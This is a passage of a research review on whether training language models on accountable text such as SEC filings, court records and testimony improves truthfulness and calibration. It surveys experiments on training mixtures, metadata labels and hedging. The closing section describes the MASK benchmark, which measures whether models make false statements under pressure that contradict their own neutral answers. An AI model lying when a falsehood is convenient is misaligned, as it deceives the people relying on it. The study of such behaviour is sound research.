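The hypothesis depends on false statements appearing together in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to check this with a dataset of articles in which annotators had labelled events. They kept the roughly 71,000 events whose labels expressed certainty and called 2.1 per cent of them "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They took this as evidence that false assertions cluster.

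*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, uses the label for events that did not happen according to the text. Annotators judged this from the text alone, so the label doesn't mean that an assertion is false. In one example, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The stop gets the label because it never happened, but the sentence may be accurate. Similarly, an accurate article about a cancelled tour may mention several concerts that didn't take place.

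Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the articles in *MAVEN* from Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news. Outright falsehoods are probably rarer in Wikipedia than in most web text, so the numbers show that reports of non-events cluster but give little evidence about lies or mistakes.

The idea that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, remains plausible. People who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others, and Llama's behaviour after false statements is what the hypothesis predicts. But it may hold least well in accountable text. Even a fraudulent annual report is mostly accurate, so a model that has learned this pattern will be more likely to accept the report's false statements. It would be less likely to accept a false claim on a conspiracy forum, where more of the surrounding statements are false.

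### Errors that a whole profession repeats

Some kinds of error in training text may also influence a model less than others. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

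Researchers often test such models by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one, but this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 4 per cent, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model considers it no more likely than not. Krestnikov instead measured

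P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + the sum of P over every possible error).

A model with no preference scores 50 per cent on this measure, however many forms the errors take. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent. It would have scored 77.6 per cent if the correct answer had been compared only with the error that appeared in training. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers, but they also assigned probability to answers that never occurred in training, which could hide a small preference.

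In the main tests, models of every size showed no preference for correct solutions over errors that followed a consistent false rule. They scored between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, and most of the shortfall below 50 arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and therefore more probable. Krestnikov repeated the comparison with larger models and added a third kind of error, in which the last digit of one number in the problem determined how far off the answer was.

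| Kind of error | Share on the correct answer, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Error that depends on a digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The low score in the last row could mean that the models had become less sure of the correct answer, not that they had come to prefer falsehood. In the size that Krestnikov examined most closely, the correct answer was still more likely than the particular error the pattern predicted. One exception to the result for consistent rules was a rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution. It left the correct answer with 55.6 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

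A model's preference for truth seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov claimed that models prefer truth because it is simpler to describe than falsehood, but withdrew the claim after two experiments designed to support it failed under the stricter measure.

Many errors in accountable text, such as typing mistakes or a witness's faulty memory of a car's colour, are closer to the random kind. The comparison is imperfect because Krestnikov's text also contained a correct version of every error, whereas nobody else may have recorded the car's colour. Other errors are common to a whole field. If every lender in an industry used the same formula and it underestimated defaults, their filings would all contain the same predictable error. These results suggest that a model trained on those filings would have no particular tendency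 to prefer the correct figure.

A model would then favour whichever answer was more common in its training text. Krestnikov's models favoured the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when solutions from the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90 per cent when the ratio was 80 to 20. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models still gave the correct one 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent that frequency alone would give it.

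Legal penalties do little to prevent errors shared across an industry, because people who follow standard practice usually believe what they report. The few who dispute the industry's accounts may be short sellers posting on message boards, and a developer could filter their posts out of the training data as unreliable.

Arithmetic differs from most subjects people write about because a model can learn the rule that produces correct answers. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. Models preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. They therefore don't seem to favour truth over consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose either, at least in models of up to 86 million parameters.

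### What is true and what sounds true

Common misconceptions sound true to most people, so a model that has learned which claims sound true would do well on most statements and badly on these. Wen and colleagues found swings between judging what is true and judging what sounds true. The examples in their prompt fit both equally well, and only the 564 test claims, such as "Frogs are reptiles", could distinguish the two.

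The swings reflected more than measurement noise. Over the same period, the models' results on ten common tests, including sentiment labelling and general knowledge, stayed stable. A single further training step hardly changed their behaviour, so the changes built up over many steps. On the related arithmetic test, averaging five saved versions of a model reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them. Larger models gave the better kind of answer more often, but not consistently.

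Wen and colleagues think that deep and shallow ways of processing text compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the model's recent training text helps determine which one it uses. In a small-scale test, they selected portions of OLMo 3's original training text that had seemed to encourage real calculation, and others that had seemed to encourage copying a pattern. Further training on either selection made the 32-billion-parameter model's behaviour more stable in the intended direction, while with random text it continued to fluctuate. The experiment used the arithmetic test, so it remains unclear whether selecting training text could also keep a model truthful.

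If pretraining could teach a model to distinguish what is true from what merely sounds true, accountable text would not be an obvious choice for doing so. Most statements in a company filing are both true and plausible, so they would do little to teach the difference. Passages in which a plausible claim turns out to be wrong would be more useful. Some accountable documents contain these, such as a cross-examination that shows a convincing witness to be wrong or a notice that restates a company's profits, but such passages are a small part of accountable text.

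### Retraining a model on falsehoods

A truth direction gives little protection if further training can change which facts lie on each side of it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tried to overwrite well-known facts in four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model. They chose 52 facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck or that the capital of France is Marseille. They then continued pretraining the models on many passages about these facts, written in the styles of encyclopaedias, news reports, academic papers, forums and social media. The false passages stated their claims without hedging.

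When 10 per cent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the passages were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least nine-tenths were. The largest model (7 billion parameters) reached about 64 per cent. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly replaced correct answers with false ones instead of becoming less certain. The switch was often sudden. When all the passages were false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

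Early in this training, a model could also defend its new answer, for instance by saying that helium has four protons. Later, its explanations became repetitive text, which suggests that the training had damaged the model more generally. This training was extreme because the text covered only 52 facts. In real continued pretraining, a falsehood would be one claim among millions.

The results at 10 and 50 per cent are more relevant to accountable text, where true statements usually outnumber false ones. They suggest that occasional errors about a well-known fact do limited harm if most passages about it are correct. But a small company may be the only source for its own revenue. If that figure is false, every passage about it could be false, and the model would have no earlier knowledge that contradicts it.

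Churina and colleagues measured which answers the models preferred, but not whether the false claims had also moved to the true side of the models' truth directions. If they had, a model that repeated them would be honest but wrong, as Evans and colleagues feared. If they had not, a classifier might still detect the error.

The false beliefs did not lead to general untruthfulness. Six of the eight comparisons on TruthfulQA and a test of how well models follow people's preferences showed no significant change, though common-sense reasoning became much worse. The false answers that made Joshi and colleagues' model less truthful covered a wide range of misconceptions, whereas Churina and colleagues' falsehoods concerned a few unrelated facts. Accurate text may have equally narrow effects, so a model could learn the correct figures for thousands of companies without much change in its TruthfulQA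 score.

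## What happens when the training mixture is changed

A direct way to test whether accountable text makes a model more truthful is to train one model with it and another without it, then ask both the same questions. This is a mixture ablation, an experiment that adds, removes or reweights one source of training text. Wang and Levy ran a similar experiment with BeanCounter, their dataset of 159 billion tokens of company filings, but they measured offensiveness and financial skill, not truthfulness.

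### Further training on company filings

Wang and Levy began with two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Microsoft's Phi-1.5. They continued pretraining each one on a billion tokens of filings, sampled from every year in the dataset, and compared the result with the original model.

| Test | Pythia-1.4B | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of web text (lower is better) | 5.8% → 3.9% | 2.2% → 1.8% |
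| Finding names in financial agreements (F1 score) | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.74 |
| Judging the tone of financial news (F1 score) | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| MMLU-Pro, hard questions in many subjects | 11.3% → 11.3% | 17.0% → 12.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 25.0% → 26.7% | 27.3% → 24.8% |

The clearest change was a fall in toxic output, of 33 per cent for Pythia and 18 per cent for Phi-1.5. The models continued about 100,000 passages from web pages, and an automatic classifier judged the results, so luck in the choice of passages can't explain the drop. But Wang and Levy compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with copies trained on a billion tokens of other polite prose, such as press releases or cookery books, which might have had the same effect. They also trained each model only once, because of the cost.

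They suggest that the models learned from civil exchanges in the filings, such as one between PepsiCo's chief executive and a shareholder. A simpler explanation is that the models picked up the style of business prose, in which insults are rare. Neither explanation implies that the models became more truthful, because misleading filings such as Enron's were probably as courteous as any others.

The gains on the financial tests were only 0.01 to 0.03 points. The sentences in the names test came from eight agreements in the same SEC database as the training text, so some of them may have been in the training data. Familiarity with financial language also helps on both tests. A model can correctly label Goldman Sachs as an organisation, or falling profits as bad news, even if it can't distinguish true statements about them from false ones.

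Phi-1.5 lost some general knowledge after the further training. Guessing scores about 10 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and the training removed almost two-thirds of Phi-1.5's margin over guessing. Pythia was close to guessing both before and after, so its scores give little evidence of whether it lost knowledge.

Wang and Levy's central hypothesis was that filings are more factual and less toxic than web text, but they tested only the part about toxicity. They did not fact-check a sample of filings, and they did not test either model on TruthfulQA or a similar benchmark.

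BeanCounter is also a weaker test of accountability than it appears, because Wang and Levy removed the numeric tables from the filings, which would have taken out most balance sheets and income statements. These are the parts that auditors check most closely and that a false certificate is most likely to concern. Much of what remains is prose, including forecasts and risk warnings, where the law gives companies more freedom.

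Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, also kept only the prose of company filings. He continued pretraining two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens of annual reports, quarterly reports and the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before a vote. Both models became better at predicting filings they had not seen. Most of the improvement came in the first 200 million tokens, and their ability to predict Wikipedia text hardly changed.

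Ponnock thinks that the later tokens mainly refined the models' terminology and phrasing, which fits the style view. But he measured only the loss, which can fall whether a model has learned stock phrases or facts. The stable loss on Wikipedia doesn't show which one it learned either, because the average over 4 million tokens would barely move if a model changed its answer about broken mirrors.

### Models built from legal and government text

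Some developers have trained models almost entirely on legal and government documents, mainly to avoid copyright disputes. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes a collection of more than 132 million such documents for the KL3M family of models, including regulations, patents, contracts and congressional hearings. Bommarito and colleagues selected documents by copyright status and licence terms, not accuracy, and left out Wikipedia because its licence imposes conditions on reusing its text.

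Much of this collection isn't accountable text. Regulations and contracts mostly set out what people must do. They make few claims about the world, so they contain little that their authors could be penalized for getting wrong. Testimony at congressional hearings comes closer, because witnesses can be prosecuted for lying.

ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-3.7b Model*, the page for a KL3M model with 3.7 billion parameters, reports a perplexity of 2.0 on legal text and 18.3 on Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely tokens. When the developers gave the model the heading "Governing Law", it wrote three nearly identical contract clauses. This shows that the model can write in a legal style, but not that it knows what is true. ALEA Institute also describes the model as low in toxicity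 but lists no truthfulness score for it.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) compared KL3M's dataset with seven other training mixtures. For each, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 28 billion tokens under the same conditions, then given seven tests of common sense and general knowledge. The KL3M model had the lowest average score, 36.2 per cent, and the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages, had the highest, 43.7 per cent. The tests did not include TruthfulQA. A model trained on no Wikipedia and few pages about everyday life could do badly on them without being more inclined to repeat falsehoods.

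The Common Pile combines 30 sources of openly licensed text. To decide how much of each to use, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the larger sources and gave it the same kind of tests. They then raised the share of sources that had produced good models and lowered the share of those that hadn't. The table shows some of the resulting choices for a trillion-token training run, where a quarter means that the model was trained on only a quarter of the source.

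| Source | Times used | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers from peS2o | 6 | 27.4% |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 6 | 13.5% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 6 | 8.6% |
| Medical papers from PubMed Central | 1 | 3.7% |
| US court opinions | 1 | 1.9% |
| US patents | ¼ | 4.1% |
| US Government Publishing Office | ¼ | 0.2% |

These choices don't match how accountable the writers are. Stack Exchange users, many of them anonymous, risk little more than a poor rating from other users, yet their answers appear six times and court opinions once. Medical researchers face the same professional penalties as the researchers whose papers are in peS2o, but the medical papers appear only once. The tests measured school knowledge and common sense, so the low weight for court opinions doesn't mean that they make models less truthful. But a developer who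 selects text by its effect on standard benchmarks won't necessarily end up with more accountable text.

High weights also need some caution, because Kandpal and colleagues assumed that the smaller sources were good and used them six times without testing them. These sources probably include British parliamentary debates and documents from US regulators, which together hold less than 4 billion tokens.

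Another problem is that a model trained on the Common Pile might score well on TruthfulQA from memory. One of the corpus's smaller sources, a set of exercises for language models, includes TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice questions.

### Labelling documents with their web addresses

A developer can also leave the documents as they are and tell the model where each one came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a web address such as "en.wikipedia.org" in front of every document for the first 90 per cent of pretraining. They used plain documents for the last 10 per cent so that the finished model would work without addresses. They computed the loss only on the documents, so the model never had to predict an address.

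The source view predicts that including web addresses in the training data should help, because an address makes it easier to connect a claim to its publisher's record. The main experiment seemed to support this. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 38.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2 per cent for one trained without addresses. The other results are less encouraging. DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4 are three collections of web pages, and DCLM is the most heavily filtered.

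| Model size and training text | Without addresses | With addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |

Across the four model sizes trained on DCLM, the average scores with and without addresses differ by less than a tenth of a point. The largest gain was on C4, which could mean that labels are most useful when text quality varies a lot. But the C4 model without addresses did unusually badly, and the one with addresses did only slightly better than its counterparts trained on the other collections.

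Gao and colleagues then replaced each address with a random string. The model scored 37.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, close to the result with real addresses, so it didn't need to recognise reputable sites by name. It could have learned from scratch which strings came with reliable text, much as the models in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment did with random tags. However, labels that gave only a document's topic and genre worked just as well, at 38.6 per cent. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping similar documents together. They don't know whether the model also learns which groups are better.

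TruthfulQA scores also changed in ways that have little to do with reliability. The model without addresses scored 39.1 per cent after a tenth of its training, higher than either finished model, and then fell as training continued. When every training document had an address and the final plain stage was omitted, the TruthfulQA score rose to 41.0 per cent, but the average over all ten tests fell from 55.7 to 50.3 per cent.

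Putting a web address in the prompt had a similar effect on models trained with and without addresses. When Gao and colleagues put the invented address "www.factcheckfun.com" before the TruthfulQA questions, the score rose by 1.6 points for the model trained with addresses and by 1.9 points for the one trained without them. Both models apparently predicted the sort of text such a site would contain. The address "en.wikipedia.org" also made both models' output less toxic, though the effect was stronger in the model trained with addresses. Since adding an address to the prompt can reduce toxicity, the fall in toxicity that Wang and Levy found may also reflect a change of register.

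Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method. They used a different dataset and different testing software, and either might explain the result. A variant that mixed labelled and plain documents throughout training raised the average score over nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 per cent when the prompt included five worked examples. Without the examples, the gain was 0.2 points.

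Fan and colleagues also labelled documents with quality scores from a classifier that rated how educational each page was, but this didn't help. The result is some evidence against the idea that simply marking accountable text as high quality would benefit a model, though the study didn't test on TruthfulQA and educational value isn't the same as accuracy.

### Accurate text without penalties

Wikipedia is a useful comparison because most of it is accurate but its contributors face no legal penalty for errors. If accuracy were enough, further training on Wikipedia should make a model more factual. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that it hardly did. This result counts against the accuracy explanation but doesn't refute it, because a model already trained on Wikipedia may have little left to learn from it, whereas most of BeanCounter would be new.

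Training on correct text can make a model less truthful, as happened when Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on trivia questions. Brief question-and-answer training may change how a model responds to any question, for example by making it more likely to answer confidently when it should reject the premise. Training on a billion tokens of annual reports, which contain few questions, might not have this effect.

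### Why these comparisons are hard to interpret

Almost every change to a training mixture alters several things at once, the simplest of which is subject matter. Kandpal and colleagues note that scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, depend heavily on how much the training text covers blogs, hobbies and sport. TruthfulQA has a category of questions about law, so a model trained on many court opinions might score higher there just because its training covered more law. Researchers can check for this by scoring each category separately and by training a comparison model on another kind of legal text, such as student guides or law firms' blogs.

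Under a fixed training budget, every added document displaces another. Replacing gossip sites with filings might improve a model because it trains on less gossip, but replacing Wikipedia with filings could make it worse, no matter how accurate the filings are.

Writing style is harder to control, because lawyers and accountants write in a recognisable way. A model trained on their prose may hedge more or deny claims more often, and habitually denying claims can raise its score on TruthfulQA's newer format. One remedy is to have another model rewrite the accountable and comparison texts in the same plain style. Researchers would need to check the rewrites, because a careless paraphrase could turn "may have breached" into "breached".

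Some accountable sources are also too small to form a large share of a training run without repetition. The Common Pile holds about 1.3 billion tokens of documents from US regulators, which would have to appear nearly 80 times to make up a tenth of a trillion-token run. Court opinions would need about five repeats, while BeanCounter, with 111 billion tokens after deduplication, would need none. A model trained on the same small collection 80 times may memorise it, so a fair comparison would repeat the other text equally often.

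Results from one model may not hold for another of a different size, as the experiments with addresses showed. They also depend on when researchers stop training and how many examples the prompt contains. Repeating only the last part of training makes results look more stable than they are. Gao and colleagues trained the final tenth of their 1.6-billion-parameter model three times, on different text each time. The three models, which shared the first nine-tenths of their training, scored between 34.7 and 35.5 per cent on TruthfulQA. A separate run on 1.5 times as much text scored 37.8 per cent, even though the score had mostly fallen with further training in the original run.

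TruthfulQA also has too few questions to detect small effects. Suppose two models differ on 15 per cent of the 817 questions, with one right and the other wrong. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of

√(0.15 ÷ 817) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. A gap of less than about 2.7 points could easily be luck in the choice of questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, researchers would need about 3,000 questions, and they would still have to train each model several times.

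### Experiments that would isolate accountability

None of these studies varied the penalty for falsehood while keeping the authors and subjects the same. Four kinds of comparison would come closer to doing this, and BeanCounter already contains material for three of them.

Researchers could train one model on companies' quarterly reports and another on the same companies' press releases about those quarters. This would hold the company, the period and most of the subject matter constant. Investors can sue over either document if it is misleading, but only the report carries the officers' certificate, so the experiment would compare stronger penalties with weaker ones.

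The researchers would first have to separate the two kinds of text, because companies often attach press releases to their filings. Wang and Levy illustrate notices of one-off events with an announcement from the drug company Progenics, which reported a quarterly profit of $37.0 million in 2014. Its chief executive spoke of "extraordinary progress". Most of the revenue was a single $40.0 million payment from a partner, without which the company would probably have made a loss.

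The announcement disclosed that payment, and the official report would give the same profit. The two kinds of document are therefore more likely to differ in emphasis than in their figures, and testing models only on the profit would miss that difference. A better question would be whether Progenics could expect a similar profit the next quarter. If models trained on reports answered such questions better than models trained on press releases, even after both were rewritten in the same style, accountability would be a plausible reason. The comparison would still need to account for length and detail, since a quarterly report contains more information.

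A deposition is sworn testimony that a lawyer takes before trial. Many expert witnesses also give interviews or appear on podcasts, where a careless answer has few consequences for them. A deposition and an interview with the same expert both consist of spoken questions and answers, so they differ less in register than a filing and a message-board post do.

The main weakness is that one side usually pays the expert, and the other side's lawyer asks most of the questions. A deposition might therefore be more guarded or more partisan than an interview for reasons unrelated to the oath. Researchers could reduce the problem by using court-appointed experts, though there are fewer of them.

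Depositions would also be hard to collect in bulk, since many never become public. If a typical deposition has 80,000 tokens, it would take 12,500 of them to match the billion tokens Wang and Levy used. A smaller fine-tuning experiment is more realistic. It could show whether training on the sworn answers makes a model more truthful, but not whether the effect would persist if the answers were mixed with trillions of other tokens.

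**Filings before and after a change in liability.** Wang and Levy's dataset runs from 1996 to 2023 and records when each filing became public, to the second. It therefore covers several years on either side of 2002, when Congress began to require officers' certificates. A simple comparison of earlier and later filings would be misleading, because business, accounting and language all changed over the same period. Researchers could use filings that never needed a certificate, such as notices of one-off events, to estimate what would have happened anyway. They would train four models and calculate

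effect = (certified forms after − same forms before) − (other forms after − other forms before),

where each term is the accuracy of a model trained on those filings. If accuracy rose from 62 to 67 per cent for the forms that gained a certificate and from 60 to 63 per cent for the others, the estimated effect would be 2 points. The test questions would need answers from outside the filings, or the models would get credit for repeating whatever the companies had said.

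This design assumes that both kinds of filing would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful because the 2002 law also tightened the auditing of annual reports, and the Enron scandal may have made managers more careful with some documents than with others. The estimate would reflect the combined effect of the reforms, not the effect of the certificate alone. Researchers couldn't use the dataset to study the safe harbour for forecasts, which Congress created just before the dataset begins, or the recent fall in enforcement, which came after it ends.

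Wang and Levy put about 308 million tokens of filings from companies that the SEC had charged with fraud into a separate part of the dataset. Researchers could match each of these companies with one of similar size, in the same industry and year, that had not been charged, then train one model on each group. Because both groups wrote under the same laws, this would test the effect of false statements, not of accountability. It is still worth doing, because the accuracy view would be much weaker if the two models turned out to be equally truthful.

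A null result might also mean that the two groups were too similar. Fraudulent reports are mostly accurate, and some filings in the fraud group may date from years when the company was honest. The clean group would also contain undetected frauds. If 10 per cent of companies commit fraud and a third of those are caught, about 7 per cent of the companies never caught are committing it.

Researchers could get a more precise test by asking the model about figures that the SEC found to be false. They would have to change the companies' names first, because a model that had read about Enron elsewhere might already know the answer. They could then add varying numbers of independent reports of the correct figures to the training mixture, and see how many it takes before the model stops repeating the false ones.

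## Whether gains reach calibration and honesty in finished assistants

Most of the experiments on training mixtures measured how often base models, or models fresh from continued pretraining, were right. But people mostly use finished assistants, and more accurate training text doesn't guarantee two things they need from one: confidence that indicates when to check an answer, and statements that don't contradict the assistant's own answers elsewhere.

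### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A tester sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers × |accuracy − average confidence|).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence, and 45 of these (75 per cent) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60 per cent confidence, and 26 of these (65 per cent) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 points.

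The calibration error depends on how the answers are grouped. With all 100 answers in one group, average confidence is 78 per cent and accuracy is 71 per cent. The error falls to 7 points because overconfidence on some answers partly cancels underconfidence on others. Groups of fixed width can also end up nearly empty, so *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used 20 groups with equal numbers of answers. It also used the Brier score, which penalises a model that is calibrated but uninformative, like a forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain.

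Measured calibration also depends on how the tester measures a model's confidence. Kissling and colleagues had models choose between sentences that placed a person's death in different countries, and took the probability of the chosen sentence as the model's confidence. OPT-6.7B, a base model, had a calibration error of about 15 points with one phrasing of each fact and about 2 points when the researchers averaged over five phrasings. A study of whether filings improve calibration could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on how it measured confidence.

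### Calibrated to what people write

Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect base models to be calibrated in the sense that their probabilities are close to the frequencies in their training text. If a model gave too much probability to all the passages it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower its training loss. Training should make such an easy improvement.

Those are frequencies of what people write. The model that gives the mirror superstition a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text, but 0.7 is far too high as a measure of confidence that broken mirrors bring bad luck.

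The two kinds of calibration agree where authors are usually right. OpenAI found the pretrained version of GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, perhaps because exam questions in its training text mostly came with correct answers. This is the best argument that accountable text would improve calibration. If more of what people write on a subject is true, a model that matches how often they make each claim will have more accurate confidence on that subject.

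The argument doesn't extend to hedges. Suppose filings contain 100 sentences about risks that have already materialised and 100 about risks that have not, and lawyers put "may" in 90 of each to keep the company's legal protection. Half of the hedged sentences then describe hypothetical risks, the same share as among all the sentences, so "may" doesn't indicate whether a risk has materialised. Now suppose scientists write "may" in 80 of 100 sentences about tentative findings and in 20 of 100 about established ones. A hedged sentence then describes a tentative finding 80 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model could learn from scientific papers when claims are doubtful and learn from filings mainly when lawyers hedge.

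Even an informative hedge expresses the author's doubt, which may have little to do with what the model has learned. A finance chief states her company's revenue without hedging because she has the accounts. A model trains on thousands of reports written in that confident tone, but a small company's revenue may appear in its training data once or never. When the model continues a passage about such a company, the most likely text is a confident sentence with a guessed number. Accountable text could therefore teach a model to sound most confident about the facts it is least able to supply.

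### Why a calibrated base model states some falsehoods

The earlier result about birthdays extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved for a model that writes without a prompt. They define calibration over pieces of information, not tokens. Take all the claims that a model generates with a certain probability. If the model is calibrated, those claims should appear in natural text with that probability on average. The theorem says that, with a chance of at least 99 per cent,

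rate of false claims ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true claims ÷ possible false claims) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n.

For example, suppose a model has a miscalibration of 0.05 and is trained on a million documents in which half of the facts appear once, and there are 100,000 possible false claims for every true one. The bound is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.44, so at least 44 per cent of the claims the model generates would be false.

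The theorem holds only under certain conditions:

- The facts are arbitrary, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, so nobody can work out an unseen one from the others.
- Each document contains at most one such fact, and the training text contains no errors.
- False claims vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, all the unseen claims are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions that relax this condition.

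No such bound applies to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Genres of accountable text differ in how often they repeat facts. A listed company's revenue typically appears in its annual report, a press release and, for comparison, the next year's report, while what a witness saw on a particular evening may appear in only one transcript. On this account, a base model should be more likely to invent testimony than to invent the revenue of a large company.

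The theorem also applies whether or not authors told the truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, when it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. If the source were a fraudulent company's filings, the company's false profits would count as facts and the correct figures as hallucinations. Penalties for lying can make more of these "facts" true, but they don't reduce the number of statements that a model invents.

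The bound includes a term for miscalibration, so a developer can reduce false claims by giving up this kind of calibration, for instance by training a model to say "I don't know" where human authors would not. Such an assistant can still be calibrated in the everyday sense, with the right level of confidence in the answers it does give. Developers would have to achieve this in post-training.

### Whether hedges track confidence

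When an assistant writes "probably", it would be useful to know whether it is in fact less sure than when it writes nothing. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined this in 13 assistants on 11 sets of questions. They asked each question repeatedly and measured confidence by how often the new answers agreed with the original sentence:

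confidence in a sentence = 1 − (answers that contradict it ÷ answers sampled).

If 4 of 20 further answers contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in it is 0.8. Liu and Cohan then averaged this figure over all the sentences containing a given hedge. The test is lenient, since "perhaps" can mean any level of confidence as long as a model uses it consistently.

Within one set of questions, the models used hedges fairly consistently. The average confidence for a hedge predicted a model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. Applying the average from one set to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same model's "probably" could therefore express a different level of confidence in an answer about medicine than in one about history.

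The models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. For the largest Qwen3 model tested, it dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore usually learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

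Agreement between repeated answers is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model that repeats the same superstition 20 times counts as certain. Liu and Cohan also told the models to hedge when uncertain, an instruction ordinary users rarely give.

Earlier models rarely hedged unless prompted to. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023. Only 5 per cent of the answers to plain questions expressed any confidence or doubt. When prompts encouraged such expressions or step-by-step reasoning, 20 per cent of answers were worded confidently and 14 per cent doubtfully. Of the confident answers, 47 per cent were wrong, compared with 68 per cent of the doubtful ones. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but confident answers were wrong too often to be relied on.

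Leaving doubt out of an answer can also mislead people. In a small experiment with trivia questions, people treated plain answers, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, as confident. They relied on these answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty.

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people. It distinguished hedges that point to evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but gives no basis for the uncertainty. The models' essays contained about twice as much performed hesitancy as the people's. The sample is small, but a model that had learned caution as a writing style might fail in this way.

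Whether a model can benefit from training on hedged documents may depend on its size. Kissling and colleagues inserted "possibly" and "certainly" into statements of fact and looked at how the models' probabilities changed. The words had little effect on small models, while larger ones began to adjust their confidence to match. A small model trained on scientific papers might therefore miss information in scientists' hedges that a larger one could use.

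### Separating honesty from accuracy

A model can also be accurate when asked a neutral question and then say something false because the situation rewards it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that keeps these apart. It has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The procedure is as follows:

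1. The tester gives the model a task in which a false statement about the fact would be convenient, for example writing a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, there are two more questions about related details.
3. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief. Otherwise, the model has no belief on the matter.
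4. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer. A lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts the belief. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the facts.
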